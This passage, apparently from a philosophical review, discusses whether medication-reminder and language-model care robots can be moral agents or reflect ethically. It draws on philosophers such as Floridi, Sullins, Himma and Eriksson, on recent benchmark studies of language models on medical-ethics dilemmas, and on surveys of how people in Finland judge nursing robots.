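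In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf object to the choice of level of abstraction. They distinguish the user's view of a machine from the designer's. If a table controls the machine's behavior and the machine cannot modify that table, the designer can see that the machine differs from a human being. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Floridi's reply to this kind of argument is that if seeing a machine's mechanism disqualifies it from moral agency, neuroscience might one day disqualify all humans too.

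That reply answers the claim that mechanism rules out agency well, but it helps less in deciding which level to use after an accident. People investigating the woman's stroke need the designer's view, because they want to know why the robot stayed silent and how to prevent that from happening again. Floridi's own rule is that the purpose must justify the level, so they should probably not describe the robot as an agent at all.

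### Sullins's three conditions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but asks for more. He starts from guide dogs. People praise the dog as well as its trainer, although the dog is not a person, and he thinks some robots already have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer. A robot is a moral agent, on his account, if it meets three conditions:

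- It is significantly independent of its programmers, operators and users. This means only that nobody directly controls it, so a tele-operated surgical arm fails.
- Its behavior is complex enough that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The intention may be merely apparent.
- People can make sense of its behavior only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone, such as a duty to care for its patients. Its "belief" in this duty may also be merely apparent, as long as it guides what the robot does about moral problems.

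The reminder robot meets the first condition, since nobody steers it when it offers a dose. It fails the second because the doctor's figures and a short principle explain everything it does. The woman might say the robot is determined to make her take her pills, but she doesn't have to say this to explain its behavior. The robot fails the third condition for the same reason.

A robot driven by a language model comes closer to meeting these conditions. Suppose the woman tells it that she has stopped taking her blood thinner because she bruises easily. It asks when the bruising started, says that it is concerned, and offers to call the nurse. Nobody is directing it, so it meets the first condition. It also comes close to meeting the second, because the billions of numbers in its network explain very little about why it acted this way, and even its engineer would probably say that it was trying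 to help.

The third condition is harder. The model's training text includes writing by and about nurses, so it may speak of duties simply because nurses do. Its actions over the following days would be better evidence, such as whether it asks about the bruising again the next morning, calls the nurse if it said it would, and refuses if a relative asks it to hide a missed dose. If it did these things reliably, across situations nobody had scripted, its behavior would be difficult to explain without mentioning a responsibility to the patient. Sullins would then have to count it as a moral agent, whether or not it felt anything.

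In 2006 Sullins wrote that no available robotic caregiver met all three conditions. Language models have weakened that judgment, mostly on the second condition. They also show that his test depends, awkwardly, partly on how much the people explaining the robot know. If researchers learned to trace each of the robot's answers to a simple cause inside the network, the robot could stop counting as a moral agent without having changed. Sullins says that the level of abstraction has to be reasonable, but gives little guidance on which levels are.

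He argues that people should not use robots that fall short of full moral agency as if they were full moral agents, and that most of the praise or blame for what these robots do belongs to their owners and operators, as it does with guard dogs.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness because only a conscious being can sensibly be held accountable. Praise and censure make sense as responses to a being that can feel pride and shame, so scolding the robot for ignoring a refusal is pointless if it can feel neither. Himma doesn't rule out future artificial moral agents, since he allows that a machine sufficiently like a human being could be conscious.

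Carissa Véliz makes a related argument, as Ulrich and colleagues report, that algorithms cannot be morally accountable because they are not sentient. Véliz calls them "moral zombies", after the zombie of philosophy, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. For example, a robot might tell the woman that her bruises must be frightening although it has never felt fear.

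Deborah Johnson's objection, as Behdadi and Munthe (2020) describe it in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, rests partly on where a machine's purposes come from. She argues that causes can explain any behavior, but that behavior counts as action only if the agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states explain it. A computer's purposes come from its designers, and in her view it remains a product of human decisions however independently it behaves. Johnson therefore calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents.

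Calling the robot a "moral entity" still gives it a place in ethics. When the reminder robot asks the woman a third time, it applies someone's opinion about how far to press a patient. That opinion may be wrong, whereas a stone that fell on her would reflect no opinion at all. Brey (2014) similarly calls artifacts "moral factors" because they affect moral outcomes without being agents.

If engineers somehow built a robot that felt shame, it would satisfy Himma and Véliz, but Johnson could still object that its purposes came from the engineers. Her opponents answer that parents and teachers shape people's purposes too. The strength of that answer depends on whether a programmed machine can act for moral reasons of its own.

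### Other minds and organizations without feelings

One of the two main replies that defenders of mindless morality give to the demand for consciousness is the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another person's experiences, so a patient who thinks that her nurse cares about her is relying on what the nurse says and does. *Moral encounters of the artificial kind* argues on these grounds that moral agency cannot require inner states. If behavior is sufficient evidence in the nurse's case, it is unclear why it should not be sufficient for a robot.

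The reply shows only that people might be unable to tell whether a robot is a moral agent. Consciousness could still be necessary for moral agency. A doctor who can't tell whether a patient is in pain doesn't conclude that pain is a kind of behavior. Behdadi and Munthe attribute to Johansson the view that moral agency may well require a mind, but that people should treat anything that shows the usual signs of a mind as if it had one.

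Those who side with Himma can also question whether a machine's words are good evidence that it feels anything. Patients have more evidence of a nurse's feelings than her words, because she has the same kind of body and brain as they do and has presumably been ill herself. A language model learned to talk about fear from people who had been afraid, so it can produce the right words whether or not it feels anything. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a nurse. But this doesn't show that the model feels nothing, and Behdadi and Munthe think that people in this debate too often assume that advanced machines could not be conscious.

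The other reply is that organizations can be moral agents without feeling anything. A hospital deals with patients and suppliers, makes decisions and changes its policies after mistakes. People say that it acted badly without meaning that it feels shame. Floridi concludes that moral agency can't require a psychology. He also rejects the idea that the real agents must always be the individual people behind the organization, because many people's actions can together cause harm that no single action would have caused.

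Critics can respond that a hospital is full of people who feel shame and can act on it. After the woman's stroke, its managers can listen to her family, recognize that they were wrong and change how the hospital works. The hospital as a whole feels nothing, but it can respond to criticism because its members can. A robot has no members, though it belongs to an organization that does, so the hospital example seems to support holding the hospital accountable for its robot more than holding the robot itself accountable.

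Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the term "moral agent" means. Floridi and Himma agree that it makes no sense to blame a machine without a mind. Himma concludes that the machine is not a moral agent, whereas Floridi concludes that some moral agents are not responsible. Neither conclusion would change what a clinic should do with a faulty robot.

### Which practices should include a robot?

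Behdadi and Munthe find that writers use several concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them, so many apparent opponents are not really contradicting each other. They propose dropping the question of what moral agency is and asking instead how far machines should take part in the human practices that normally assume it. They suggest that people could settle this without using the term "moral agent".

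When a patient refuses medicine, nurses record the refusal and explain what they did about it, and there is a good case for requiring a robot to do both. Nurses also make promises. If the woman who refused her medicine asks the robot not to tell her daughter, it shouldn't promise this unless its settings prevent it from telling the daughter. Colleagues may reproach a nurse who ignored a patient's wishes, but reproaching a robot achieves nothing unless it leads someone to change the machine. A clinic could reasonably include a robot in some of these practices and exclude it from others.

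The proposal faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include all those people may let in machines that don't belong. For example, a requirement to feel pride and shame might exclude a person whose illness has dulled both. Clinics might avoid this with different rules for people and machines, but they would then have to justify the difference.

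Whether to include a robot in the practice of blame depends on what blame is for. If it is meant to make wrongdoers feel how serious their actions were, Himma's question about consciousness matters again. Reprogramming may work better than blame if the aim is to improve future behavior. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the old arguments are still useful, but they want people to apply them to a practical decision.

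Their argument for caution is less convincing. They suggest that if people have to risk a mistake, it is better to wrongly treat something as a moral agent than to wrongly exclude one. In a clinic, the first mistake can injure patients, because a nurse who thinks of the robot as a colleague who will answer for its refusals may stop checking them herself. Wrongly excluding a robot might be unfair to it if it has a mind, but a clinic could still use and supervise it.

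### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reviewed three foundational papers and ten published between 2017 and 2024. Of those ten, they judged that one openly favored developing artificial moral agents, two clearly opposed it and seven were neutral. The sample is too small to measure opinion, particularly since a single reviewer found the papers by following citations. The review takes its three criteria for an artificial moral agent from Floridi and Sanders, which suggests that their 2004 argument is still in use. It also covers Amanda Sharkey, who, like Johnson, calls robots moral entities, because people are always involved somewhere in making or training them.

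Floridi and Sanders accept moral agents that are not responsible. Daniel Tigard suggests the reverse, that people could sometimes treat a machine as if it were responsible without thinking it is a moral agent, which he calls artificial moral responsibility. As Ulrich and colleagues explain, he also thinks people can ask a system's programmers or users to take responsibility for behavior they could not have foreseen.

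Ulrich and colleagues, writing for nurses, maintain that AI systems are not moral agents at present and that health professionals should not confer that status on them. They leave open what later systems might become. They are also wary of the industry's new terms "agents" and "agentic AI". Companies use these terms to sell software that carries out tasks with little supervision, which is very different from what nurses mean by a moral agent.

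Part of their conclusion follows from their definition of a moral agent as a *person* who can tell right from wrong and be held accountable. Their argument from nursing practice doesn't depend on that definition. They point out that a nurse assessing a patient uses gesture and eye contact to acknowledge the patient's strengths and fears, and they think this has value in itself as well as helping the assessment. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, likewise argues that good care needs a significant amount of human contact. Floridi and Sullins would reject the requirement that a moral agent be a person, but a robot could meet all of Sullins's conditions and still provide no human contact.

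Ulrich and colleagues cite a more practical standard from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing, which divides moral agency into three elements: awareness of an ethical issue, a moral choice, and action on that choice. The reminder robot selects an option and carries it out, so it has something like the last two. Awareness is more doubtful. When the woman says no, the robot records a refused dose, but its designers had already decided that a refused dose raises an ethical issue. A language-model robot might notice her bruises even if nobody had listed them in advance, but it could also miss them, or talk about them fluently without connecting them to her reasons for refusing.

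## The view that applying rules is not ethical reflection

Critics of machine ethics think that deciding what matters is a large part of ethics, so a machine that applies other people's principles leaves much of the work to those people, however good the principles are. In their view, the machine does not engage in ethical reflection, which involves noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, and being able to question the principles used to weigh it. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* (De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes a "wide conceptual gulf" between machines that simply do what is ethical and genuine artificial moral agency.

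### What reflection requires beyond the correct answer

Suppose the woman refuses a vitamin and tells the robot that it upsets her stomach. Missing a vitamin does her no harm, so the robot accepts the refusal, which is the correct output under the published medication principle. But her husband died in the spring, she has stopped opening the curtains, and yesterday's lunch is still on the table. A visiting nurse might put these things together and realize that the woman has given up looking after herself, in which case the refusal may matter a great deal. GenEth's robot could respond to the curtains only if somebody had already listed them as a relevant feature.

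A patient's stated reason for refusing a drug can hide fear as well as despair. A patient might say she is too busy to take her blood thinner when she is actually afraid of it because her sister bled to death on the same drug. If the robot reminds her again of the risk of a stroke, it responds to her stated reason without addressing her fear.

Reflection can also lead someone to reject a principle. Suppose the clinic's rule is to tell a relative after two refusals, and the woman goes quiet whenever her son's name comes up. A thoughtful nurse might make an exception for her, but might also conclude that the rule is bad, because nobody asked the patients which relatives they trust. Medicine's turn away from paternalism was a large-scale change of this kind. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) dates it to the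 second half of the twentieth century.

Software engineers use "reflective" in a weaker sense. Ranisch and Salloch report that some credit networks of AI programs with "reflective reasoning" because the programs store past decisions, evaluate them and refine their strategies. A medication robot that reflected in this sense might learn that the woman takes more tablets after breakfast than before, but it would not consider whether it ought to get her to take them.

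The critics also care about why an agent does the right thing. A nurse might stop pressing the woman because the decision is hers, or because his shift ends in five minutes. Catrin Misselhorn (2022), in the handbook chapter *Artificial Moral Agents*, recalls Immanuel Kant's example of a merchant who deals honestly only because honesty is good for business. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the place where thought becomes practical, which suggests that a moral judgment should motivate the person who makes it as well as describe the case.

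Finally, someone who has reflected on a decision can answer for it. When the woman's daughter asks why nobody called, GenEth's robot can cite its principle, but if the daughter replies that the principle is wrong, the robot has no further answer. A nurse could defend the weight she gave to the mother's wishes or admit that she had misjudged them.

Nurses on a busy ward also mostly follow protocols, and usually they should. Critics claim that a nurse can question the protocol when something seems wrong and that a robot cannot. Their claim about the robot is the one that needs an argument.

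### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) offered two such arguments in a paper about autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. The philosophical commentary *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument about codes in three steps, which carry over to a medication robot:

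1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The argument for step 2 comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment needs general principles at all, since a fact that supports an action in one case can count against it in another. If the woman has lived with her illness for twenty years, that is usually a reason to accept her refusal, because she knows what she is refusing. But if those years have worn her down until she no longer cares what happens, the same fact is a reason to ask her more.

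A programmer could try adding exceptions. The rule "accept a considered refusal" might get an exception for recently bereaved patients, and that exception might get its own exception for patients who had refused the drug before the bereavement. The list could grow long, but the bigger problem is probably that the robot would still have to recognize a considered refusal. A further rule, such as "the patient can explain the risks", doesn't settle this, because someone in despair may explain them perfectly. Some philosophers conclude that people need moral judgment before they can use moral principles. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, describe a similar difficulty in engineering, the Interpretation Problem, in which any symbols a designer gives a machine can be read in many ways, including ways the designer never meant.

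The Andersons would reply that a medication robot faces only a few kinds of situation and needs far less than a complete code. That is fair for decisions about the drugs themselves. But the robot works in the woman's home, where refusing a vitamin can be the first sign of an unrelated problem.

### What language models change

Purves and colleagues spent little time on step 1, which seemed to follow from how people program computers. *Should we stop killer robots* objected as early as 2015 that a machine might infer its own principles from a large set of cases. GenEth already did this on a small scale, though the short list of bounds it inferred is still a code.

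A language model instead learns through training that adjusts billions of numbers until it can predict the next words in a vast amount of text. Further training favors the kinds of answers people prefer. Developers may write guidelines for this second stage, but nobody gives the model an exhaustive list of moral principles to look up. No programmer wrote a rule about curtains, but a current model given a description of the curtains, the lunch and the vitamin will very likely mention grief or depression.

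A defender of the argument could answer that the model still runs on step-by-step instructions, so it must contain a code. But this changes what "codify" means. McDowell and Dancy deny that people can reduce moral judgment to a list of principles and apply it. They give no reason to rule out a computation, perhaps a huge and unreadable one, that produces the same judgments. If "codify" means writing a usable list, language models cast serious doubt on step 1. If it means carrying out any computation, step 1 is true of every computer, but the philosophers' case no longer supports step 2. The argument needs a single meaning that makes both steps true, and it's hard to see what that would be.

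None of this refutes McDowell or shows that language models have moral judgment. The machines that discuss hard cases most fluently are ones that nobody tried to program with a complete moral code, roughly as McDowell would have predicted. Purves and colleagues listed other things that judgment might require, including consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to bring principles and cases into agreement. They thought computers could have none of these, partly on the authority of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that discrete instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. His doubt has less force against machines that don't learn from discrete instructions. Experiments can now partly test whether these machines have anything like practical wisdom.

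A machine's lack of judgment may matter less if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Purves and colleagues distinguish errors about the facts, errors in carrying out a decision and errors of moral judgment, and accept that machines might make fewer of the first two. *Should we stop killer robots* gives the hypothetical case of a soldier with sound moral judgment who still picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier. A nurse who has good judgment but visits only twice a week might likewise be worse for the woman than a robot that has no judgment but never misses a dose.

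### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore have another argument, meant to hold even if a machine decides as well as a person does. Adapted from war to medicine, it runs like this:

1. Whoever makes a grave decision about another person should make it for the right moral reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have certain attitudes, such as a belief and a desire, or must take some fact to count in favor of the act.
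3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting machines make grave decisions about people, even when they decide well.

Purves and colleagues support step 1 with a thought experiment in which an army recruits sociopaths who always obey the laws of war but are unmoved by any moral reason to do so. Most people would be uneasy about this policy even if the sociopaths' conduct were flawless. A family might feel the same about a nurse who respected their mother's refusals only because he found arguing tedious. Purves and colleagues allow that a machine's much better record could outweigh this objection.

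*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) responds that a machine that can't act for bad reasons may be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Similarly, in a hospital, a tired nurse may give up on the woman too soon, or press her harder because she was rude the day before, while a reminder robot will do neither. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) rejects the original argument as unsound even for weapons.

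Step 3 depends on what beliefs and desires are. On the standard theory, which Misselhorn traces to David Hume, a reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", usually a desire. The nurse, for example, wants to prevent a stroke and believes that calling the doctor will help. Donald Davidson thought that such states require complex language, which he believed only humans had. Daniel Dennett is usually read as requiring much less. If people can best predict a machine by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, he calls it an intentional system, whatever is going on inside it. Ranisch and Salloch add that some philosophers credit AI with acting for reasons without requiring mental states at all.

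By Dennett's test, a medication robot might act for reasons, but the case that it acts for the reasons it *gives* is stronger for the simpler kind of robot. When GenEth's robot cites the harm of a missed dose, the harm score did produce its decision, and anyone can check this by changing the score. A language model that calls the nurse might explain that it was concerned about the woman's bruises, which is plausible, but something else in the network may have produced the call.

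Reasons also matter in practice, whatever theory of the mind one holds. A nurse who accepts today's refusal out of respect for the woman's choice will act differently tomorrow if she is confused, because then there is no considered choice to respect. A nurse who accepts it to avoid an argument will probably accept tomorrow's as well. Both nurses act the same way today, but only the first is safe to leave in charge. Purves and colleagues would think this leaves out the central moral point of their objection, and perhaps it does, but this practical difference is the part a hospital can investigate.

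### Values that somebody else installed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, are willing to suppose that a robot has every capacity that moral agency requires. They argue that it would still not be morally responsible, because of how it came to have its values. In outline:

1. An agent is responsible for acting on its values only if it is autonomous with respect to them.
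2. It is not autonomous if others gave it those values in a way that bypassed its own ability to assess and revise them.
3. Designers and programmers give robots their values in this way.
4. Therefore, a robot is not responsible for acting on its values, whatever else it can do.

"Autonomous" here means self-governing, not just working without human direction. The argument draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two professors. Ann has become devoted to her work over many years. Beth cares much less about hers, until brainwashers hired by her dean secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses doing so, but many people feel that her new life is not really her own. Since the two women now share the same values, the difference must lie in how they acquired them.

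Human upbringing seems to pose a problem for this argument. The woman's nurse learned honesty and kindness from parents who didn't ask her permission, and she later learned to respect refusals at a nursing school that would have failed her if she hadn't. Hakli and Mäkelä's defenders can reply that upbringing mostly works through a child's developing abilities. A child asks why she has to be kind, tries being unkind, sees what happens, and as a teenager may reject half of what her parents taught her, but Beth had no chance to do any of this.

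This reply seems right about teenagers but is much less convincing about infants. A baby's first likes and attachments come from genes and parents, before the baby has any ability that they could bypass. A new robot likewise has no earlier values for its makers to override. In that respect it is more like the baby than like Beth, so step 2 does not obviously apply to it when it is first switched on. The test should be what it can do with its values afterwards.

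Today's robots have little control over their values. A language-model robot may criticize the clinic's notification rule eloquently, but the criticism does not normally change the network that produced it, and the company decides what the next version will be like. De Togni and colleagues point out that people can very easily modify a robot that follows ethical rules so that it follows unethical ones. A nurse is harder to corrupt, partly because she can see what is happening and resist. The argument therefore succeeds against today's robots because they lack this control, not because their values came from somebody else. It would be much harder to apply to a robot that could revise its values for good reasons and keep the revision when its owner disliked it, though few clinics would want such a robot.

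Seeamber and Badea compare a machine that learns values by observing human behavior to a child whose abusive parents teach it that abuse is right. They mention Tay, a chatbot that learned to make racist remarks from Twitter users. Most people would blame a man raised by abusive parents somewhat less but would not usually excuse him entirely, because they expect an adult to have had some chance to see other ways of living. That suggests responsibility comes in degrees, which Hakli and Mäkelä's unqualified conclusion tends to obscure.

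Their conclusion is also about responsibility and leaves open whether a robot can reflect. Beth might reflect brilliantly on the woman's refusal, using the values the brainwashers gave her.

### Caring as a response to suffering

Nursing theorists raise an objection that has less to do with judgment than with what a patient needs from the person at her bedside. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, base theirs on the work of the Finnish theorist Katie Eriksson. Eriksson's theory of "caritative" caring takes its name from *caritas*, a love or compassion that answers another person's suffering. The argument has a simple shape:

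1. Caring, in the full sense, means responding to a suffering person with compassion and responsibility, and judging freely what would be good for her in this situation.
2. Robots carry out programmed functions, within parameters and toward goals that other people have set.
3. Therefore, robots can support caring but cannot themselves care.

Eriksson lists seven ethical categories of caring, among them dignity, invitation and responsibility. "Ethical freedom", the caregiver's freedom to go beyond procedures for the patient's good, bears most directly on reflection. Suppose the woman finally admits that she stopped the blood thinner because she would not mind having the stroke. A nurse who cares in Eriksson's sense will probably forget about the tablets for a while. She may sit down, say very little and be late for her next patient, using her own judgment about how long to stay because no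 protocol specifies it.

Step 2 describes a reminder robot well but a language-model robot less well, because nobody programmed most of what a language-model robot says. Andtfolk and Estman maintain that nobody can cultivate the capacity for ethical response in a robot and that only humans have ethical freedom, but they mostly assert this rather than argue for it. Their theory starts from relations between human beings, so it offers little to persuade someone who thinks that machines might one day deliberate.

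Step 1 is more defensible. The despairing woman needs somebody who cares whether she lives. A robot might detect her despair, ask about it gently and call the nurse at once, which would be useful. But if nothing matters to the robot, she still hasn't received what she needed, even if talking made her feel better. Some patients may not mind, and a person who is ashamed of her thoughts might even find it easier to tell a machine, because it can't be shocked. That is a reason to let her talk to it, but it doesn't make the conversation the care that Eriksson describes.

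Andtfolk and Estman draw the moderate conclusion that robots should monitor patients, give information and help with routine tasks, which may leave nurses more time for caring. De Togni and colleagues take a compatible position and suggest studying the "ethical human-machine system" as a whole instead of asking what the machine can do alone. A robot that notices uneaten meals and a nurse with time to visit could together respond very well to the woman's suffering. But if the robot handles her refusals so smoothly that no nurse hears about them, the two could respond worse than the nurse would alone.

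### Altered dilemmas and other tests of language models

Many researchers have tested language models on medical ethics since 2024. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a model notices the details of the question it is given. They changed a crucial detail in well-known puzzles and dilemmas, then ran each question ten times across seven models, according to Mind Matters (2025).

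In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. For one question, the researchers rewrote the riddle to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In a familiar ethics case, parents refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents agreed to the transfusion, many models still recommended overriding a refusal the parents had not made.

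A nurse who made the second mistake would alarm her colleagues. Mount Sinai, the New York institution where some of the researchers work, compares the errors to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. The comparison is reasonable, since people also misread altered versions of puzzles they know. But the study can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose examples to illustrate a pattern of failures they had already noticed, and because the models they used, such as ChatGPT-o1, are no longer current. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) describes similar rigidity in clinical problems, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to ethics.

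Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of newer models in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 new dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research and public health, and asked each of five models three times for a yes-or-no answer on whether to take a proposed action.

| Model | Answered yes | Same answer in all three runs | Median confidence the model reported |
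|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Pairs of models agreed in 79.0 percent of comparisons. They would have agreed fairly often by chance, because every model answered "no" more often than "yes". Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, a moderate level of agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

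Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest of the five models, never changed an answer, but it also rejected five out of every six proposals. Its consistency may reflect a tendency to reject proposals more than an ability to assess the cases. The models' reported confidence was also a poor indicator of consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest confidence but gave mixed answers in 6 of the 60 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest and was consistent in all 59 cases it answered.

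Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers, and they state that the results do not establish whether any recommendation was ethical. The dilemmas were also short, with a median of 18 words, and as with the questions for GenEth's panel, someone had already picked out the relevant facts.

Comparisons with clinicians have a different weakness. In the preprint *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) found that models agreed with one another 76.8 percent of the time, physicians with one another 55.9 percent, and models with physicians 57.9 percent. The models therefore agreed with a physician about as often as another physician did. Because the models learned from much of the same text, their agreement with one another should not be treated as agreement among independent experts.

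The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a case in which a dying patient could not make decisions and had not named anyone to make them. All five AI models tested gave the sensible answer that nobody should rely on AI alone to decide whether to withdraw care, but their answers left the decision to the physicians or an ethics committee. The ethicist Dr. Goodman objected that only a surrogate should decide, and that the law typically requires hospitals to find one among the patient's family and friends.

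Developers can improve the scores. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, LLaMA and Gemini on patient-autonomy cases, the category that includes a patient refusing medicine. Established techniques for adjusting the models' responses brought all three significantly closer to human answers, but Mugu and colleagues still urge great caution in using such models for medical ethics. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to give acceptable answers. It is ambiguous as evidence of reflection, because a model can move toward the expected answer without better understanding why people expect it.

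In *Towards Assessing Medical Ethics from Knowledge to Practice*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on PrinciplismQA, a set of 3,648 questions they built around the four principles of medical ethics. The models did better at recalling the principles than at applying them to realistic cases. Students often show the same gap, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people. But it does show that a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence of what a robot would do when the woman pushes the tablets away.

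### Good answers and the reasons for them

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) name a distinction that recurs in these tests. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is the ability to produce them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning from its training text without understanding it.

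The two nurses who leave the woman alone perform equally well, but only one of them is competent in this sense. An observer could tell them apart only by changing the situation. A competent agent should be ready to change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

Language models have both ignored morally relevant changes to a case and responded to irrelevant ones. The transfusion case changed the most relevant fact, the parents' consent, but many models still gave the old answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) reports the opposite failure. It used "moral machine" dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, and changed only the labels attached to the options. Even very subtle changes of this sort could alter a model's apparent moral preferences. A nurse whose view of a patient's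 refusal depended on whether the form called it "option A" or "option 1" would not be judging the refusal on its merits.

These results are evidence against competence in the models tested, but models may still respond to something of moral importance. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested two models and people on everyday, sacrificial and medical dilemmas. Both models often avoided direct personal harm, and their choices were more mixed in high-stakes medical cases than in everyday ones. People were more willing to accept direct harm in some cases, though both groups often judged inaction to be immoral. The models' answers varied with the kind of case, but it is less clear whether this was because of what was at stake for the patients or because medical stories are usually written differently from everyday ones.

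Better tests are not difficult to imagine. The following ones use the refused medicine, and each would need many unpublished cases and repeated runs.

| Part of reflection | Test | Evidence in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an unlisted fact | Supply a week of ordinary household details, with the bereavement and the uneaten meals scattered among them, and ask only about the tablets | The model raises her state of mind without a prompt, and does not do so when the details are innocent |
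| Questioning the principle | Supply a clinic rule that works for most patients and harms a few | The model explains what is wrong with the rule, proposes a better one and can say what the change would cost |
| Acting because of the reason | Ask what would reverse the verdict, then change exactly that; in other runs, change only wording, labels or order | The verdict follows the stated reason and ignores everything else |
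| Answering for the verdict | Challenge a sound verdict with a bad argument and a poor verdict with a good one | The model gives way only to the good argument |

A model that passed all four tests would have done much more than match a panel of ethicists, and it would be unreasonable to insist that it was only applying rules. Passing would mean less if its developers had trained it on similar cases, because the facsimile problem would return. Researchers should also give the tests to nurses. Some would fail, and a standard that many good nurses cannot meet is a poor reason to exclude robots. Researchers could supplement these tests of conduct by studying the network itself, which might show whether the bereavement affected the verdict.

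Behavioral tests cannot settle some of the critics' claims. No pattern of answers could prove that the robot feels anything when the woman says she would not mind a stroke, and someone who accepts Eriksson's account of caring may think that such feeling matters most. Tests also cannot show that respecting her refusal is the right principle, just as the ethicists' agreement could not show that GenEth's principle was right. Hakli and Mäkelä's objection would still apply to a robot that passed every test in the table, because they object to where its values came from.

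## How people judge robots that make moral decisions about patients

A robot that handled refusals well would still work among patients, relatives and nurses with their own opinions about what it should do. Psychologists have studied these opinions mostly by asking people to read short stories about a nurse or a robot and rate how the nurse or robot behaves. In several stories, a patient refuses medicine.

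### Interviews in Finnish care homes

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, report five studies that use a scenario in which a doctor orders a nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. For the first study, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents of care homes in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97, and read them a version in which a robot nurse carries out the order. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over their treatment. Many residents thought about this so intensely that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

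The interviewer also asked participants how they would feel if a human nurse had done the same thing. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know exactly what she was doing to the patient. Many others said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons, and she could ask the doctor what the order meant. One 91-year-old woman worried that with a robot she would not know whether the doctor had really ordered the drug.

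Two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When they imagined a human nurse instead of the robot, about half held the nurse responsible, but they still considered the doctor highly responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible for the forced medication, but they were adamant that the robot was not. These fractions are rough because they come from only 30 people. The residents heard only the version with forced medication, so the interviews can't show how they would have judged a robot that left the patient alone.

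### A nurse, a robot and an order to use force

The other four studies were experiments that varied the story. In each version, set in 2035, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine that the chief physician insists on. The patient is cared for by a human nurse in some versions and a robot in others. The nurse's experience or the robot's database shows that the patient could do without the medicine. The nurse or robot then either forces the patient to take it or defies the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and responded to ten statements, such as that the nurse's actions were morally right, necessary or inhumane. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more favorable judgments.

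In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo rated the robot that used force about 0.97 points lower than the human nurse who did the same. They gave the robot and the nurse about the same score when the patient's refusal was respected, so they marked the robot down for using force rather than for making a decision in itself.

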